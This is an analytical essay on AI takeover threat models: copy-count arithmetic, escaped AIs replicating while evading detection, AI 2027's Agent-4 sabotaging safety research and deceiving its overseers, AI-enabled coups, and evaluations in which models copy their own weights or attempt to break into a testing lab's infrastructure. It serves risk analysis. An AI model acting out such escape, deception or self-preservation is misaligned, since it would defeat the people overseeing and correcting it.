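In the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat everyone if there were enough of them. After describing the usual worry, that a superintelligence would win with plans and weapons nobody else could think of, Karnofsky sets it aside and considers AIs that can do roughly what a skilled person can do working remotely from a computer. Karnofsky assumes that these AIs all want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and examines only whether they would succeed. The essay compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

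The numbers come from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky takes both from a report by Cotra, choosing figures that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. Training takes 10^30 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. After training, the developer can spend the same amount of computing on running copies:

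10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP per second = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of running time, or enough to run 300 million copies for a year. The chips used for training could run all 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or 1.2 billion if it took three months. The 1.2 billion copies would use the same total amount of computing in three months.

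Karnofsky points out that several hundred million AI workers would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The AIs could then earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies of themselves on each chip.

The result is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, the compute used for training and the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is about a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and his training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of what would be available in 2036. Using ten times the running compute and a tenth of the training compute leaves three million copies, still slightly more than the US armed forces with their reserves. Karnofsky says that using the report's central assumptions throughout would give more than 300 million copies, but human-level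 AI would then arrive later. Under this formula, a breakthrough that reduced the compute needed for training would make the first population of AIs smaller, unless it also reduced the compute needed to run them.

### What the world's chips could run

By 2026, researchers could base such estimates on real hardware. Jason Li's October report, summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. Karnofsky's 300 million is about two to nine times the estimate for frontier models, so the world could come within a factor of ten of that figure almost a decade before 2036.

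But the two estimates count different things. Karnofsky's copies all run on one developer's chips, whereas Li's estimate covers chips owned by many companies and governments. Li's agents also run on today's models, which can't replace a skilled remote worker at every task, though they are faster.

Estimates based on the brain give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* calculates that OpenAI could run only about 100,000 workers if each needed 10^15 FLOP per second, a common guess for the human brain. That is hundreds of times fewer than Epoch's main estimate. With Karnofsky's figure of 10^14, the same chips would run a million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents soon after AGI. These estimates vary far too much to support a single number for the first AI population.

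The world's capacity to run agents is also growing quickly. It grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. However, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Rogue agents would have to buy, steal or hide inside capacity that other people wanted, and paying customers tend to notice when a service slows down.

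### Getting from numbers to power

A large population of AIs would still be vulnerable, because people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment in safety. They might recruit people to rent it for them, or deceive a company about what its servers were doing. In Karnofsky's main scenario, the AIs behave well in the meantime, while companies create more of them because they are profitable.

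Karnofsky doubts that a balance of power between companies or countries would help, because if AIs cooperate with each other, their total strength compared with humans is what matters. He also expects warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and people still go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. That comparison only partly favors the AIs, because governments put down many revolts and rebels can't be sure in advance that others will join them.

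*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* criticizes Karnofsky's essay for describing little of the world in which the takeover would happen. At 2021 prices, 10^30 FLOP would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Chips will be much cheaper by 2036, but according to the critique, governments would probably still pay for and direct much of the work. They might then use the AIs for weapons, surveillance and mining instead of the scientific research and trading Karnofsky imagines.

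The critique also argues that probably no one could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop people from getting in each other's way. New products would still need prototypes, factories, trials and regulatory approval, while the first developer's monopoly might last only six months to two years. The critique acknowledges that research may be easier to split up than other work, that companies would have years to prepare, and that AIs could supervise other AIs. Some agents already supervise others on small projects, but managing a team of ten is weak evidence that they could manage a million.

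These are better arguments against a sudden economic boom than against a takeover, since rogue AIs could ignore regulators and might need only a small fraction of the copies for their plan. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* doesn't treat such large numbers as critical to the conclusion, which it presents as plausible.

If its point about governments is right, takeover may even be easier. Rival countries that feared sabotage would build AI sites with their own power supplies and protection against missiles. Karnofsky's AIs have to acquire a headquarters in secret, but here people would build one for them. From outside, a site that protects AI from foreign spies could look the same as one that protects a rogue AI from its owners.

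Whether AIs would cooperate with each other is harder to judge. Copies of a model should be able to predict each other well, but *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* notes that humans have evolved together for hundreds of thousands of years and still often can't make promises that others believe. Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on cooperation, because if the 300 million AIs don't trust each other, any of them might inform on the rest.

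### Starting from one escaped copy

Limiting the number of AIs would not necessarily prevent them from multiplying and taking over. Karnofsky considers a world that runs human-level AI on only a tiny share of its chips. Carl Shulman describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In this scenario, one AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some people and starts making money, which pays for more copies. To outsiders, it might look like an ordinary group of people renting servers for a trading business. Karnofsky thinks reasonably competent people can find many security holes, so the AI might not need to be an exceptional hacker.

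An AI that doubled its number of copies every week would go from one copy to a million in 20 doublings, which would take less than five months. But it would have to avoid discovery each time. If each doubling carried a 5% chance that someone would notice and stop it, it would have about a 36% chance of reaching a million. At 20% per doubling, its chance would be about 1%. So defenders don't have to be very good at catching any one theft or suspicious payment, provided they get many opportunities and share what they find.

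Once copies have spread, getting rid of all of them could be much harder. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster of chips that nobody monitors. If only a few people had the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could rarely be sure that no other copy existed. The hardest case is a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning it can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and adjust when people try to shut it down. *The Closing Window* adds that some such models might spread widely and still be unable to do large-scale harm.

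*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND Corporation exercises in which participants planned for a crisis of this kind, a "robot insurgency". They gave priority to analysing AI and cyberattacks quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and having a detailed response plan before the crisis began. These measures would help even if nobody could find every copy of the AI, because a hidden AI that can't break anything important has little to bargain with.

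### Two stories that use disease

In many scenarios where an AI seizes control from outside, the AI has a weapon, often a disease, as well as copies of itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project summarizes one such story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The AI releases a biological weapon that kills many people, and it gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. It still needs people, so it uses the disease to make them work for it.

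The scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ends in extinction. According to SuperSummary's study guide, it begins when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model called Sable. Sable later goes through an expansion phase, and there is a global pandemic. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a video version, says the pandemic comes in several waves. It also says Sable has abilities that the best models of the time lacked, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. This makes it much easier for Sable to hide its plans, because Galvanic can't read them as it could if they were in English.

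Sable starts out only slightly smarter than people. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call an AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems, even if top humans still do better at a few tasks. They call an AI superintelligent only if no person or real-world group could compete with it in any practically important domain. They made Sable superhuman but not superintelligent at first, partly to show that superintelligence is "plausibly overkill" for causing extinction.

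They also meant the story to be slow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which might have made it superintelligent almost immediately. But the slower version also depends on some convenient choices. For example, no other AI in the story is as smart as Sable, which the book's website defends as partly realistic. A rival AI of similar ability, working for people, could make the expansion phase much riskier for Sable.

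None of these stories comes with a full list of the abilities it needs, so sorting them by level involves some guesswork:

| Scenario | About human level | Above human level | Below human level | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's large population | Research, business, persuasion, finding security holes | Numbers, copying | Physical work | The copies don't cooperate, or people shut down data centres early |
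| Karnofsky's single escaped AI | Persuasion, earning money, finding security holes | Copying | Physical work, legal standing | Someone notices while there are few copies |
| The two-year scenario | Bargaining with governments | Perhaps biological research | Physical work | Countries refuse the deal, or make their own vaccine |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario | Perhaps a few tasks at which top humans still win | General problem-solving | Physical work at first | Galvanic or a rival AI discovers the plan |

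Physical work appears in every row, and each scenario needs people to do it for at least part of the story.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, took the opposite approach to these stories. Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

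Nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The team thinks some people would survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter because humans are too numerous and spread out. Extinction by disease is harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. But the team considered even deadlier combinations of diseases possible, and the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, but gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI got enough of them produced without anyone stopping it.

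The study therefore supported its hypothesis less clearly than the headline version suggests. Two of the three threats could in principle kill everyone, though both would be immensely difficult to carry out. The team concluded that to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without people.

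An AI that wanted control rather than human extinction would not need the first or last of these. It would still need influence over physical systems, and anyone helping it would have to stay deceived, willing or afraid.

Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar objection with a historical example. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after losing about 0.01% of its population. But this figure excludes the soldiers who had already died, and the German army was already in the country. The Dutch also had an enemy to surrender to, one that could credibly threaten to bomb another city. The example shows that defeating a country can take very few deaths, but an AI outside human control would still need some equivalent of the German army.

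Existential Risk Observatory also criticizes RAND for not explaining why an advanced AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat. The criticism is fair, although no study could cover weapons that nobody has thought of. The study does not prove that AI is safe, but the claim that a superintelligence would find some other way is hard to disprove. The full RAND report contains more useful evidence for the critics. It considers three ways AI might cause the use of nuclear weapons and treats two as serious risks. These are that the AI deceives the people with authority over the weapons, or that it gains unauthorized control of the systems.

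### Power stations and spare parts

RAND's fourth condition is the self-sufficiency discussed earlier, which an AI that fights from outside could need long before everyone was dead. If a pandemic or cyberattack kept enough people from working, power could fail within days or weeks, and the data centres would fail soon after.

Electricity would be a more urgent problem for an AI than new chips. If a tenth of its chips failed every year and it couldn't replace any, it would still have about half of them after six or seven years.

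The simplest solution is to keep people alive and working, as in the two-year scenario. The plan then resembles hostage-taking much more than war, but the hostages run the power stations that the AI's servers depend on. They could sabotage the AI, or find out which threats it couldn't carry out without harming itself.

A second possibility is that the AI survives on a tiny scale. Solar panels can last for decades, and a few robots with some chips and panels might scavenge parts from abandoned buildings and slowly expand. This might work if all humans were dead, but if many survived, they would have years to find and destroy a small group of machines that couldn't easily replace its losses.

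Robots would make the AI less dependent on people. RAND has separately warned that a software update might one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. Seizing robots would be much faster than building them, and people would already have paid for them. But robots built for warehouses and kitchens may not be able to repair a power station, and they would need spare parts too. The supply-chain objection is therefore strong against a sudden war of extermination in the near future, but weaker against coercion or an AI that waits until robots are common.

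### Too few chips to win a race

Lifland doubts that a misaligned AI would escape, but for a different reason. Lifland thinks it might get caught, and even if it didn't, it would probably have too little computing power to improve itself as fast as the AIs still inside the companies. The leading companies own most of the best chips, and an AI that took over many other chips would be more likely to attract attention and unite people against it. This is partly why the AI in AI 2027, a scenario Lifland helped write, stays with its developer.

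Suppose an escaped AI had a fiftieth of the chips of the company it left. It would have a fiftieth as many AI researchers and a fiftieth of the computing power for experiments. Under the square-root formula for research output given earlier, it would do research at a fiftieth of the company's speed. Improvements that took the company a week would take the escaped AI almost a year.

Epoch's data weaken Lifland's premise a little. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is used outside the leading AI companies, probably by smaller AI companies, by people running open models, and for jobs such as recommending videos. But an AI that stole some of it would have chips scattered among many owners. It could run separate copies of itself on those chips, but they would be much less suited to training a better model, which works best on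 many closely linked chips. The leading companies' share may also rise, since OpenAI and Anthropic expanded faster than the industry as a whole in 2025.

*The Closing Window* finds that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. This is compatible with Lifland's argument, because an escaped AI could be impossible to eliminate and still fall further behind every month. But it might not have to win a race if it could already do enough damage to force governments to bargain. In that case, a small share of the world's chips might be enough, since one percent of Li's frontier range is still between 330,000 and 1.7 million agents.

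Lifland accepts much of this. An escaped AI might persuade a country with chips to host it, or arrange for a foreign government to steal it. It might also be capable enough to use a biological weapon and make deals with the survivors without improving itself further. The race would also look different if the company discovered the escape and paused its research, or if the AIs that stayed behind had the same goals as the escaped AI, which could then wait for them to win.

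According to Lifland, more competition between companies would probably make escape less attractive, because people could use the other companies' AIs to watch for rogue ones. An exception is a misaligned AI whose rivals can prove it is misaligned. It would have little future at its own company, so it would have little to lose by escaping.

Lifland thinks an AI may have the strongest case for escaping if it can't give its successor its own goals. Such an AI has little to lose by trying, but it is also likely to be less capable than one that could secretly shape its successor. If Lifland is right, the AIs with the most reason to escape may be the least able to win afterwards, while the most dangerous ones stay where the chips are.

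## Gaining control from inside: when people hand over research, government and force

An AI that stays with its developer already has chips, electricity and people who repair the machines. If it also does the company's research, guards its network and advises its executives, there is much less it still needs to seize. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat AI models as a possible insider threat, much like an employee who might turn against them, because the models can have access to classified information and the staff who handle it.

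*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that people will hand control to AI "willingly and enthusiastically". Companies connect the best AI they can get to anything that makes money, and an AI able to threaten humanity would almost by definition be the best available. The essay imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies every recommendation until it understands the reasons, and the other just follows the advice. Once the AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money.

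Taking control back from AI would be harder than refusing to hand it over. If AI lets a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, removing it would look like killing 100 patients a week, even though everyone recently accepted the lower figure. MIRI also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost millions and endanger lives, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

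Trading suits the argument unusually well because its results come quickly and are measured in money. A careless airline or drug company can lose its licence, so carelessness is not always an advantage. The Edison story is also weak evidence about emergencies. In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses at enormous cost to slow a pandemic. But people were already dying by then, and the essay is mainly about a threat that experts would still be debating when it was time to act.

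### A takeover that begins inside the company

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed story of this kind. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two endings, one of which, the "race" ending, leads to takeover. Its dates are less of a forecast than the title suggests. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035, according to a note in the scenario.

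In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its current model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. By September the company is running 300,000 copies of a newer model, Agent-4. Each is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. It ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and cares very little about what people want. It doesn't try to escape, because as long as it seems trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design the next model.

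OpenBrain still finds warning signs. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Tools that examine Agent-4's internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. None of this is proof, and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the concerns, and the government joins the company in an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

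Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain. By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress. It could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it keeps earning their trust. In the scenario, this is probably the last month in which humans have a plausible chance of controlling their future.

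The takeover takes another two and a half years to complete. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and tells human workers, through phones and smart glasses, how to build them. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace and replace their AIs with a successor that those AIs designed together. It is supposed to serve both nations but serves the AIs that designed it instead. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone because people have become an obstacle to its expansion.

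The authors don't sort these steps by what each one requires, but the story supports a rough division:

| Step | Ability the AI needs | What people have to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in use, September–October 2027 | Enough deception to leave the evidence unclear | Permission to continue despite the warnings |
| Designing its successor, October–November 2027 | AI research well beyond the best human's | Freedom to do research that nobody can follow |
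| Advising the government, December 2027 | Extremely useful advice and ordinary political skill | Access to leaders and their secrets |
| Building robots and weapons, 2028–2029 | Superintelligence, to build so much so quickly | Money, land, workers and control of weapons |
| Making a false peace, 2029 | Superintelligence, to design a successor both AIs can trust | Both countries' agreement to install it |
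| Killing people, 2030 | Command of the robots and weapons it already has | Nothing more |

*AI 2027* claims that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. This is only partly convincing, because typical lobbyists don't spend hours a day with cabinet members. Agent-5 can, because its advice is better than anyone else's. But an AI might become that useful without being superintelligent. Hundreds of thousands of fast copies of an expert-level model could answer most of a cabinet member's questions before a human adviser had read them.

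The other ending shows how much the outcome depends on trust. It starts from the same point, with the same Agent-4, but AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* recounts that OpenBrain learns the model is misaligned and shuts it down, and humans stay in control. Two changed votes would have reversed the committee's 6–4 decision. In that paper's own, newer scenario, OpenBrain has two strong competitors only a month behind, which would make a pause by one company even harder to defend.

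Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that stories like this treat the physical world like a computer to be hacked. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that secretly preparing a coordinated worldwide attack would be extraordinarily difficult. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that robots and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AGI existed in data centres, but he expects the economy to transform quickly to overcome it.

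If Kaveh is right about the logistics, the takeover might finish in 2040 instead of 2030. The point of no return would not change, because nothing before December 2027 depended on new factories. The extra years would help only if people used them, for example by refusing to build more robots. Secrecy is essential for the final attack, but it matters less than Kaveh suggests for most of the build-up, which governments and investors pay for openly.

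### Would armies hand over control?

Cotra thinks countries may have to give AI military power to protect themselves. A post on Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and fix security flaws before someone else's AI exploits them. Eventually every military could depend entirely on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese military AIs were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

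In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) considers this kind of story improbable. Steckler, a former US Army company commander, is responding to Cotra and to several similar accounts, including the LessWrong post *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*. An AI trying to overcome a military could take control of the military's weapons, build its own, or use threats or persuasion to keep people from fighting back. Steckler thinks the obstacles to all three are much larger than people in AI safety tend to assume.

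Steckler's argument is very persuasive for the weapons that exist now. Steckler's company alone had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even if they had controlled the entire internet and power grid, because most military equipment is offline, physically secured and operated by people. Even "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and they need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult. But Cotra's argument is about a future in which AI runs the military, so much depends on how quickly armies could make that change.

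Steckler expects the change to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles made them obsolete, and the system that controls US nuclear forces used floppy disks until 2019. General Dan Caine, the highest-ranking US officer, has complained that the Pentagon's rules for buying equipment suit fixed hardware better than software that keeps changing, according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In the *AI 2027* scenario, bureaucracy also slows the military's adoption of AI in late 2026.

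These examples come mostly from peacetime. In the Second World War, governments quickly converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and *AI 2027* uses this as the precedent for its robot factories. Governments can also get new software long before new weapons. Security Boulevard reports that the National Security Agency apparently gained access to one of Anthropic's most powerful models while the government was officially in dispute with the company. According to Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, the US military announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in April. The new command shows the military's interest in autonomous weapons, but is little evidence of how many weapons can work without a crew. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Army Ranger, told Rodriguez in 2025 that competition would eventually push humans out of combat decisions, but that this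 would take decades.

Steckler also stresses the military's size, with over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. An AI might not have to defeat all of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that a few battalions have been enough for past coups to succeed when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening. But soldiers who might accept a general as their ruler could fight much harder against an AI. An AI would probably need much more force than a popular general has needed, though much less than it would take to defeat the whole military.

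Steckler concedes that AI could overcome any one of these obstacles but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them. As in the toy model of a takeover plan, this argument is weaker if the obstacles tend to disappear together. A government that feared losing a war might rush to buy AI weapons, cut short the tests and remove the human operators, all in the same year. A serious accident could instead stop several programmes at once.

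In the race ending, the two governments build a new arsenal and put AI in charge of it, so Agent-5 also doesn't need to hijack the existing one. Steckler expects people to become more alert to the risks of AI while this happens. In the scenario, they relax instead, because the people who warned of a disaster look more foolish with each month that passes without one.

A long record of good performance would be less reassuring than it seemed. CNAS (2026), a defence think tank, notes that making a system more capable helps if its only problem is weakness, but can make a misaligned system worse. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, better aim makes it more dangerous. An army that handed over control once a system performed well enough would not have checked whether it had the right goals.

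Steckler gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could seize military power in the next few years. These reasons are weaker for a later period in which armies have bought weapons that work without crews, and weaker still if they bought them during a war.

### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control to AI without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither could function without human work. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, much less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little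 incentive to represent its citizens.

Attempts to fix one part of society could fail because of pressure from another. Voters might want the government to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use some of those profits to influence both politicians and voters. People would also be less willing to train for work that AI seemed likely to take over, which would make replacing them easier. In the milder version of this scenario, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the extreme version, AI outcompetes them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

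For this to happen, AI would have to be a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of the jobs that give them influence. That is closer to human-level AI, including at physical work, than to takeover-capable AI. No system would need to deceive anyone or defeat an army, and the process could continue even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. A test of whether an AI could win a conflict with humanity would therefore miss the problem. It is also unclear whether the result should be called a takeover, because people might agree to every step and object only to the outcome.

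Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, since their governments can fund themselves with revenue that takes few workers to produce. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive when citizens lose some of their economic leverage. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, police and army, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need people for that work.

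Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes accounts like this for including feedback that worsens the problem but omitting feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they expect, so depositors who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Workers who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, or vote for strict limits, long before it could replace them.

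Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the problem and stop it, and answer "not necessarily", because of the pressures that spread from one part of society to another. This explains how resistance could fail, but Jedlička is right that it doesn't explain when resistance would work. A strike is most powerful while employers still depend on the strikers, but at that stage many people may not see a reason to strike. Jedlička also doesn't assume that conflict would make things safer. It could halt the process in some countries while others carried on.

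### Coups by people with AI

In an AI-enabled coup, a person seizes power with the help of AI. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Forethought, a research organization, argues that AI could remove this check on power. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that replace soldiers.

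The simplest danger is AI that openly obeys one leader. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and a crisis might leave no time to specify what the robots should do if an order is illegal. AI could also be secretly loyal. An executive could order a company's internal AI to make the next model loyal to the executive, and that model could do the same to its successor. This could continue until armies bought weapons that depended on one of these models. In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 uses the same method to pass on its own goals.

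Both routes depend on governments or armies using the AI. A small group with exclusive access to far better AI might not need that, because it could develop weapons in secret. Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence explains how such a gap could open. The leading companies are now only a few months apart, but a few months could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. If AI research ran at 50 times its normal speed, as it does in *AI 2027* by September 2027, a two-month lead would be equal to about eight years of ordinary progress in software. Everyone else might then have to rely on the company's own AI for protection against it. Rose Hadshar of Forethought has described a version of this scenario, discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which the executives of one company come to dominate the US and eventually the world.

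Keeping several companies at the same level would make this harder, but Cotra warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety. Cotra instead suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train models to obey the law rather than the company.

Steckler's objections are weaker against a coup led by a president. A president already commands the armed forces and can push them to buy a particular system. Other units may hesitate to intervene if the orders look legal. The crews who operate today's weapons could still refuse, but automation would replace them.

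An AI that helps a person seize power may need less ability than one that seizes power for itself. A robot that replaces a soldier needs a soldier's skills and a willingness to follow illegal orders. It doesn't need a plan or a desire for power, because the person giving the orders has both. So although Forethought assumes AI that is better than top experts, a leader whose army was already automated might be able to seize power with weaker AI.

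The person seizing power might also be wrong about the AI's loyalty. Forethought thinks a coup using an AI with undetected goals of its own could succeed for a while before the AI seized power for itself. By then the new ruler would have replaced the soldiers and officials who might have stopped the AI.

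## What capability evaluations show about distance from takeover

Every takeover scenario assumes that AI can do certain things, and researchers can test existing systems for some of them. Because they can't stage a takeover as an experiment, they run capability evaluations, which test whether a system can perform a task relevant to a specific danger, such as copying itself to another computer. It is hard to judge from these separate results how close AI is to being able to take over.

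### Lists of dangerous abilities

The 2023 paper *Model evaluation for extreme risks* includes an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, gives them as hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is its ability to spread copies of itself.

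Bengio and colleagues proposed seven capabilities in 2026. They kept deception, persuasion, situational awareness and self-replication, and replaced planning with a broader ability to act as an agent. They added theory of mind (working out what people believe and want) and the ability to get around monitoring. Their table does not list weapons, hacking, political strategy or AI development separately. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* gives a third list, with eight items. Some of these, such as self-preservation (resisting shutdown), are closer to propensities than abilities.

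Deception, persuasion, situational awareness and self-replication appear on all three lists, which is a reasonable argument for testing them first. But the lists don't specify how strong each ability must be, and experts disagree about which combination or level would be enough. A developer could therefore find that its model has five of the seven abilities and not know whether it is close to the threshold.

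A high score may also have little to do with danger. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Musheno argues that a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, better hacking skills don't help an AI control a helicopter that isn't connected to anything.

### Self-replication and hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built RepliBench to test the separate steps an AI would need to copy itself to new computers and keep running there. Bengio and colleagues show its results for two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps varied more. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies require.

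Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score was 68%, according to TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks*. A model could average 68% and still be unable to copy itself, for example if it scored 100%, 100%, 72% and 0% on four equally important steps. The average therefore doesn't mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was two thirds of the way to self-replication.

Other researchers tested fewer but more complete scenarios and got more worrying results. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, experimenters told a model that certain files were its own code and weights, and the model copied them to a new server. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* notes that neither of the two self-replication studies it examined showed an AI replicating without help through a realistic series of tasks, such as finding resources and avoiding detection.

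These results are also old. Otto complained in January 2026 that nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year. In spring 2026, the newest score on TakeOverBench was 13 months old. This is a surprisingly large gap for an ability that appears on every list.

Evidence on hacking is more recent. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of tests, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By mid-2026 many existing tests had become too easy for models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a replacement from Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new test measures whether a model can carry out parts of a real attack, such as running code on someone else's machine or reaching a restricted network. Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research reported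 that new models had abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

Hacking scores can be too high because models cheat. UK AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its cyber tests and treats the number of attempts it detected as a minimum. In the most striking case, a setup error had made the test impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. The run would be scored as a failure, but it is much better evidence of the model's persistence than another solved puzzle would have been.

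### Testing for power-seeking

Some researchers test propensities as well as abilities. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer inside a sealed test environment. Each model worked through ten maintenance tasks in a single conversation. It could do every task with only the permissions it needed, but extra power would have been useful. For example, when asked to create a user account that could only read certain files, a power-seeking model might also quietly give itself full control of the machine.

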